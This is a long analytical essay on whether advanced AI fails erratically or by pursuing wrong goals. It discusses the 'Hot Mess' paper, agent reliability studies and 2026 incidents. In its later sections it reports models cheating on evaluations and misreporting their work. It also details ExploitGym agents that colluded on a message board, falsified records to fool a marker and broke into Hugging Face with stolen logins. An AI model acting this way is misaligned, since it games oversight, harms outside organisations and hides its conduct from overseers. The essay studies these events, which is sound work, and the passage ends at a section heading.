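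In the Soviet case, a person stopped the error before it did damage. On the night of 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and ground radar showed nothing.

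Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't say that he alone prevented a war. But his superiors would have been deciding in a hurry, at a time of high tension, with a report from their own early-warning centre that an attack was under way.

Petrov was also right to distrust an alarm from a system that seldom gave one. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while real attacks come on one day in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, it gives about 100 false alarms and one true one. The system is right on 99.9% of days, but about 99% of its alarms are false, so an operator who trusts an alarm because of the system's overall accuracy will almost always be wrong.

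### Is there a limit to the harm?

The damage stopped in all three cases, and there is good reason to expect that errors will usually be limited in this way. An ordinary fault stays the same while people work on it, whereas a hostile opponent would react to each repair. People met no resistance when they tried to turn off Knight's server, and CrowdStrike's update didn't spread to computers it had missed. ITWeb gives the example of the millennium bug, which some people expected to bring an apocalypse. The fault had a known cause, and programmers worked hard to fix it.

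Killing everyone by mistake would be particularly hard, as the RAND study suggested. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. Power cuts and wrong prescriptions could kill a great many people, but they would not tend to reach the last few villages.

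But repairs take time, and people may depend on the system while they wait. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* compares reliance on AI to Ireland's reliance on the potato. In the 1840s, millions of poor people there lived mainly on potatoes, mostly of a single variety. When a plant disease destroyed the crop several years in a row, about a million people died of hunger and illness. The disease attacked only plants, but people could afford few other foods.

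An error can also start harm that continues after the error ends. If a government let software launch nuclear weapons as soon as it detected an attack, a fault like the one in 1983, when a warning system mistook sunlight for missiles, could start a war that people would then fight deliberately. The software would need almost no competence to cause this. Some people would probably survive even a full nuclear war, so the argument that errors are limited is a much stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt catastrophe.

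In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would keep someone in Petrov's position, but that person might not have the information he had. If AI combined the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, the officer might have nothing independent to check it against.

Biology is dangerous for a similar reason, because a pathogen copies itself. The 1977 flu pandemic killed around 700,000 people, and many scientists think it began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. An AI system that manages a laboratory could cause such an outbreak by mislabelling a sample, which takes little skill. To help create a disease worse than anything in nature, it would have to be very good at biology. The worst accidents of this kind therefore depend on AI becoming more capable, even if it never tries to outwit anyone.

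### Damage that builds up

Many smaller disruptions might also weaken economies and governments over the years, until an ordinary failure sets off a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

A simple model shows why this might be hard to notice. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures, on average, before people repair it. If *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) failures in total, which is two when *r* is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. If *r* is 1 or above, the failures can keep multiplying until something else stops them. If repair slowly gets worse, *r* rises, and little seems wrong for years until a fault no bigger than earlier ones does far more damage.

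Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea by imagining a world in 2040 where AI propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Little of this story is about malfunction, since somebody plans the cyberattack and other people use AI for propaganda and surveillance because it works. The AI has to be good at hacking and persuasion, but it doesn't need its own plan or superhuman ability in general. The story ends with the collapse of civilisation, which some people could survive.

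Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted the whole world. That example also counts against her reply, because the same connections helped people develop and distribute vaccines within about a year.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the broader criticism that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out how people organise, protest and change the law when they see their society in trouble. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary local recoveries. But she doesn't establish that the damage would outpace the repairs over the long term, and she suggests computer simulations to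 test the idea further.

### Losing control to AI that works

People could also lose control of their future to AI that hardly malfunctions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator depends on soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

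If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

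In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food or shelter. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction without any AI system seeking power or wanting anyone dead.

This route requires more competence from AI than any other discussed here, because AI would have to outcompete people in almost every role. It would also have to be fairly reliable, since a government is unlikely to let software that often fails run its courts. Frequent malfunctions would probably slow the process, so fixing them could speed it up.

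*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the competence it requires as variable. The variable rating makes sense because the category covers both the collapse of a fragile society after an AI failure, which quite a stupid system might cause, and the replacement of nearly everyone at work, which would take a more capable one.

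Jedlička doubts that people would lose power without resisting, and history has plenty of examples of resistance to new technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to object, but think that firms and countries that held back from using AI would lose out to competitors. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI disempowers people permanently only if they lose every realistic way to take those decisions back. The timing of resistance would therefore matter a lot. A strike works only while an employer needs workers, so opposition that began after AI had replaced most of them would have much less force.

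## Do more capable models fail erratically or by pursuing the wrong goal?

Much of the dispute depends on whether erratic errors or errors that consistently serve a wrong goal become more common as models improve. Knight Capital's runaway server had no goal, whereas the extinction argument describes a system that works toward the same end for months or years despite people trying to stop it. If the errors of capable AI are mostly erratic, they will resemble industrial accidents, and a system that abandons its plan halfway through is unlikely to overpower anyone. If the errors keep serving the same wrong goal, each gain in ability makes them more dangerous.

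The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that the extinction argument assumes a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or organisation does. He doubted this because people, the most intelligent animals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

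He tested it with a survey of 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, with one person taking two roles. Within each category, the judges tended to rate the more intelligent entries as less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. His judges disagreed widely about coherence, and he admitted that people may call a clever plan incoherent because they can't follow it. He also noted that a less coherent system could still be more effective, since what it achieves is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability that works toward the same goal. A system with an ability of 100 that applies half of it coherently scores 50, while one with an ability of 1,000 that applies a fifth of it coherently scores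 200. Google, for example, is probably less single-minded than it was with ten employees, but it is much more powerful.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from erratic ones. Someone asks a system the same question many times and squares the distance between each answer and the true value. The average of those squares is the mean squared error, and it always splits into two parts:

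mean squared error = (average answer − true value)² + average of (answer − average answer)²

The term before the plus sign is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The term after it is the variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. These two terms add up to the whole error because the deviations above and below the average cancel out. Incoherence, in the technical sense, is the variance divided by the whole error.

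If the true value is 10, the calculation looks like this:

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Every answer in the top two rows is wrong by 4, so the systems are equally inaccurate. Asking again and averaging the answers can remove scattered errors, since 6 and 14 average to the correct answer, 10, but it can't remove a consistent error, since the average of repeated 14s is still 14.

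### What the Hot Mess paper found

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test Sohl-Dickstein's theory on AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was on the team, which did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems from real software projects, and questions about how a model would react to situations such as changes to its training goals.

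The team usually put each question to a model at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they asked the leading models to give a probability for every option and used a version of the formula designed for probabilities. For the programming problems, they recorded which of the software's automatic checks each attempt passed. Each task had a known target, because bias can't be calculated without one.

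Their most robust finding was that, on every kind of task, models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Since models might simply guess more when a problem is hard, the team also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since some questions may just have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible.

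Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

A more artificial experiment gave a clearer result. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and then had the networks take the steps on their own. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew from about 47,000 adjustable numbers to about 5 million. The team concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

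Averaging several of o4-mini's answers cut the variance in proportion to their number, so the average of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. The bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

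### Does the error rate say anything about goals?

In the most widely discussed reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM mainly objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim. A model that always gets the same chemical formula wrong has a large bias but isn't pursuing a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment had the most bias because they were bad at the task. If bias on a benchmark doesn't measure wrong goals, then a falling share of bias doesn't show that wrong goals are disappearing.

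RobertM adds that the technical measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as perfectly coherent. Because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it also doesn't measure the total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 8 to 3, its incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though its answers have become more accurate and less variable.

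The test would also fail if a model had a hidden aim. If the model answered the way its developers wanted during the test, the few errors they saw might be accidental, and the model would look friendly and slightly erratic.

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. A language model generates text step by step, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that evolve this way steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM answered with a rebuttal written by Claude: only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems produce grammatical English, either, and language models do so because developers train them to. Companies are now putting similar effort into making agents that can finish long tasks.

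One of the Hot Mess researchers joined the discussion and conceded several points, including that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The researcher also suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The team later revised the paper, which now uses the term "error-incoherence".

The results still have some value despite these objections. A reader who defended the paper pointed out that the extinction argument predicts consistent errors. A model that was very good at pursuing goals in general but had the wrong one should go wrong in much the same way each time, because it would work out the best move for its purposes and repeat it. Frequent erratic errors are therefore slight evidence against the argument. The same reader thought the results should have been presented as "extremely weak evidence"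 that much more capable AI will be confused rather than scheming. That seems about right, particularly since the models date from 2025.

The measure also compares separate attempts, and Hägele and colleagues didn't measure whether errors within one attempt agree with each other. In the pattern 6, 14, 6, 14, each answer could be the result of a consistent push in one direction. Scatter between attempts would be a real obstacle to a takeover by many copies of a model, because Karnofsky's scenario depends on the copies cooperating, and copies with different aims would interfere with one another. It would be much less of an obstacle to a single agent with access to something important.

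### How reliability has moved beside accuracy

Erratic errors would matter less if they were disappearing as models improve. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this at Princeton. The team included Narayanan, who with Kapoor regards AI as a normal technology. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

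- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is how well it copes when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or a user rephrases a request.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its success. An agent that claims to be 90% sure should succeed nine times in ten.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm results.

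The team divided these dimensions into twelve measurements. For example, if an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because either way people know what to expect. It is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and only 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measurements to 15 models on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, and the leading companies' models had similar scores. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

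The formula explains part of the slow progress in consistency. When an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, and at a 90% success rate the score is back at 0.64. A model can therefore become far more useful without scoring higher on consistency. The measures of robustness and predictability don't have this problem, and a company that needs the same result every time still has good reason to care about consistency.

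Several later studies examined the same problem, partly with newer models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) had agents repeat 50 tasks under the same conditions. The share of tasks whose score changed ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. Agents tended to do worse the next time on tasks they had passed and better on tasks they had failed. These changes cancelled out in the average, so an agent's total score can look steady while many of its individual results change.

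*Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared how coding agents behaved when they repeated the same task. The number of steps varied by about 18% of its average for Claude and 58% for Llama 4. But an agent that took a steady number of steps didn't necessarily run the same commands or write similar code, so a single measure of consistency can mislead. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) recommends measuring reliability once agents get nearly all the answers right, because their accuracy scores are then too similar to distinguish them. It applies some of the Princeton measures to five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

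These studies show that results have remained unpredictable despite big gains in accuracy. But they measure how often an outcome changes, not what share of the error is variance, so they don't settle whether the Hot Mess findings hold for newer models. Rabanser and colleagues also deliberately left out whether an agent has the right values, so a misaligned agent could still score well.

### Failures with a direction

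An erratic agent's failures should follow no consistent direction. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and many of that model's failures went in the same direction. METR had set out to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids.

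The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. Estimates of very long horizons would have been doubtful anyway, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

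Random mistakes seldom raise a score. A misplaced comma usually just makes a program fail its checks, whereas finding a way around the checks is difficult and serves an identifiable end. The cheating is therefore good evidence that a capable model can fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. It is weaker evidence that the model has a lasting goal, because the cheating was directed at doing well on the task at hand, and METR believes that the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat.

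METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had noticed and reported this misbehaviour, which suggests that it would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would therefore worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

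In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which were not identified (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Free Press Journal).

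Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. This looks more like a directed failure than an erratic one, because the persistence that helps an agent finish more tasks could also lead it to continue when it should have asked permission. But OpenAI hadn't established the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, keep the underlying model and train it to behave correctly.

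The public evidence here is thinner than METR's. The press accounts all rely on one Wall Street Journal report and give no error rates. "Deceptive" could also cover false statements that are only mistakes. One way to tell would be to count how many of the false statements make the model look better and how many make it look worse. If a model claimed work it hadn't done about as often as it failed to mention work it had done, that would suggest mistakes. If 95 out of 100 false statements made it look better, that would be a statistical bias and much harder to explain as an accident.

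### Both patterns at once

Models can become more erratic by one measure while their remaining failures become more directed by another. Hägele and colleagues allow for this when they split bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what its training rewards and what its developers wanted. They think the second gap was negligible in their own tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it could come to account for most of the bias as models improve, because better models get closer to what training rewards.

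In an invented example, developers want the answer 10, but a flaw in training rewards the answer 12. Across three successive models, the answers get closer to 12 and vary less.

| Model | Average answer | Variance | Incoherence measured against 12 | Incoherence measured against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 | 9 | 50% | 26% |
| Middle | 13 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Late | 12 | 0.25 | 100% | 6% |

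Two groups of researchers measure the same three models correctly but see different patterns of error. Those who check the answers against the training target see errors that become entirely erratic, while those who check them against what the developers wanted see the late model miss by almost exactly the same amount every time.

The Hot Mess tasks resemble the column measured against 12, since the test rewards correct answers to science questions, which are also what people want. METR's result resembles the column measured against 10, because GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to score that METR hadn't intended to reward. This is also why Hägele and colleagues conclude that their findings make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was for.

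The same behaviour can show both patterns. An agent that cheats on three attempts in ten is erratic, because nobody can predict which three, but in each of those it may work skilfully towards the wrong goal. Running it again might give an honest result, but that doesn't help if the dishonest attempt has already made an irreversible change.

The extinction argument also depends on a model having an aim that lasts from one task to the next and that its separate copies share. Researchers looking for such an aim would have to follow a model through many unrelated tasks and check whether its failures kept serving the same end. METR's observations suggest that this will be difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and a model that can recognise a test can behave differently during one.

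## What do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of organisations unconnected to the agents' work. Some critics of the extinction argument blamed careless companies and ordinary security failures. Other observers thought the incidents matched the argument's prediction that machines would work together towards a goal and ignore the limits people had set.

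The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated it independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, though it could remove confidential details. The records were too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators didn't catch the model lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed, so the finer details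 call for some caution.

### A test that many agents couldn't pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and instructions to use that flaw, and no other method, to break in and fetch a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without open internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

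Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message where other agents would see it, and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

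Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. Submitting these would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an AI marker would check their records and fail them if they hadn't used the specified flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool this marker, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

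### From cheating to an attack

One agent with a large computing budget became the main organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier ones, while others tried to alter their own records or interfere with the marking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. When one agent hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and the result would "save hundreds".

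The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about the marking. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login details that people had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used stolen logins and flaws in the company's systems to get inside. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were already regulars on the message board. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says they went from one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

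The two reports differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled the main motive as understanding or reaching the marking system for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels closely, but either motive amounts to cheating on a test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

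The agents recognised that the attack wasn't part of their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so.

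### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had been receiving warnings since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several and failed to act on them. The table combines the Axios report with Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
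| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, and decide they needn't stop the test. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out an internal software store. Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it, rebuild it, and let the tests resume. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was. |
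| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alarm reveals intruders in OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face logins among the intruders' files and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

Hugging Face therefore caught the attack first and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended, and only because a separate intrusion set off an alarm. In that intrusion, agents running on another unreleased model used material left behind by the earlier agents to take control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

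Safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a freely downloadable Chinese model to reconstruct about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Medicare and Anthropic

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, dates the access to 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing Medicare's public inbox. The government said it had no evidence that anyone's personal health records had been accessed, and started a forensic investigation. These facts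 show more about how slowly people learn of such breaches than about what the agent was trying to do.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic had set the tests up wrongly, and that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The disclosure shows that the problem wasn't confined to one company's models. But in a test that is set up wrongly, a real company may look like a legitimate target. Breaking into it would then be a serious accident, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a deliberate breach of instructions.

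### Careless operators

Kaplan, the entrepreneur who ranks extinction by AI with an alien landing, told Mounk that the Hugging Face attack was "a total failure of the test environment" and brought to mind incompetence and negligence. He thinks OpenAI was right to switch off its safeguards for the test, much as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens, but that nobody should then be surprised by the crash. He also objects to describing the agents as a thousand hackers joining forces, because they were one program running many times. Korman, too, thinks the real danger is mundane. He thinks people who expect an all-powerful machine neglect security because they assume no security control could hold it, and so rely entirely on giving AI the right aims.

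This reading explains a lot. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, dismissed an alarm two weeks before the attack, and restarted the tests without recognising what the message board meant. Other people were also careless. Some left Hugging Face logins on the internet, and a customer of the cloud company Modal left a service open that anyone could use to run programs, as Modal's technology chief said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The agents used that service as a base. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In its preliminary experiments, the standard instructions for its released models made agents over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

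Carelessness explains how the agents got out, and better security might have stopped them, but carelessness doesn't explain why they tried. The agents went looking for other companies' passwords, which Knight Capital's runaway software didn't do. Some of the flaws the agents used were unknown even to the company that made the affected software, so a careful operator could have missed them too.

Kaplan's point about one program running many times helps explain why the agents understood one another's cryptic messages so easily. But the attack is just as worrying, because hundreds of copies cooperated without anyone telling them to. When Karnofsky argued that millions of ordinary AI systems could defeat humanity, he had to assume they would cooperate, without explaining why.

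### Imitation of learned text

The agents might also have been imitating science fiction. Mounk mentioned to Kaplan that some people give this explanation, since models learn from text that includes many stories in which machines take over.

Imitation is a good explanation for the agents' style. One greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and others wrote about sacrifice, the collective and "permadeath", a gamers' word for a character's permanent death. People write this way about such things, so a model trained on their text will too.

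Science fiction in the text the models first learned from is a poor explanation for what the agents did. Few films are about finding out how an exam is marked, and repeating a fictional hacker's lines doesn't give an agent access to a real server. OpenAI traces the behaviour to the later stage of training that rewards successful attempts. It told one agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped to produce the research model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. Science fiction can't easily explain a rise during later training, though it may have influenced the agents' wording.

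### Action towards a goal

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

Her view fits facts that carelessness doesn't explain. The agents pursued the same goal for days, dividing up the work and finding new routes when one failed. They also collected resources useful for almost any purpose. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 gave a general interest in logins or shared computing resources as one reason for joining. The extinction argument predicts this, because a system with almost any ambitious goal can use more access and computing power.

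The agents' deception was real but narrow. Agents inserted false entries in at least 96 of the records while testing ways to disguise their actions. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests meant to fool the imaginary marker. The agents often discussed how to avoid automatic security checks but very rarely how to avoid people, who should be the first concern of a machine planning to seize power.

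Other facts are also hard to reconcile with a drive for power. When agents failed to find a link between Hugging Face and their test, the main organiser seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have used up its budget. Some agents agreed to experiments that would end their own runs. After Hugging Face locked the attackers out, one of the remaining agents took the error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

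A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that sending messages and hiding information helped them do it. This explanation is compatible with the extinction argument, which never depended on malice, and these agents did treat the limits people set as obstacles to passing a test.

The commenter's explanation also leaves out the agents that helped others even though doing so harmed their own chances. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams when it gave them a tool for it, and it thinks the habit spread to situations where nobody wanted teamwork. As a result, hundreds of copies shared an aim that nobody had given them. There is no evidence that the aim outlasted the test, but a method did carry over from one task to another. Agents working on quite different problems had been leaving one another messages since May.

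The explanations are mostly compatible. Poor security gave the agents an opportunity, and their training explains why they took it. Because training is part of the cause, better security alone may not be enough. Agents that look for ways round each restriction will keep testing the repairs, which an ordinary software fault doesn't do.

### How much ability did it take?

The agents took serious unauthorised actions even though they were nowhere near superintelligent. They never discovered that their marker was imaginary, and by 13 July they still had no general way past it. Several seem to have crashed themselves while experimenting. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. Another impersonated a colleague by accident and set off an action that nobody wanted.

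This kind of malfunction does require considerable skill. The agents found flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, combined them with stolen logins, and built tools that other agents could use. GPT-3 couldn't have done any of this. A simple malfunction like the one at Knight Capital can happen in a system with almost no ability, but this kind gets worse as ability grows. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. This matches METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in laboratory tests served a consistent goal.

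### What kept the harm small?

Hugging Face did the most to end the attack. It detected the intruders, cancelled the stolen logins and shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. It later rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later staff found another version still running.

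Luck also helped. Early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know which.

The agents' aims limited the damage too. One noticed that a login it held would let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and decided not to because of the ethical risk. Others had enough access to alter the company's private code. The agents wanted information about a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything. An agent or a criminal trying to cause damage could have done far more with the same access, so the small amount of harm isn't a good measure of how well the defences worked.

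### How far is this from extinction?

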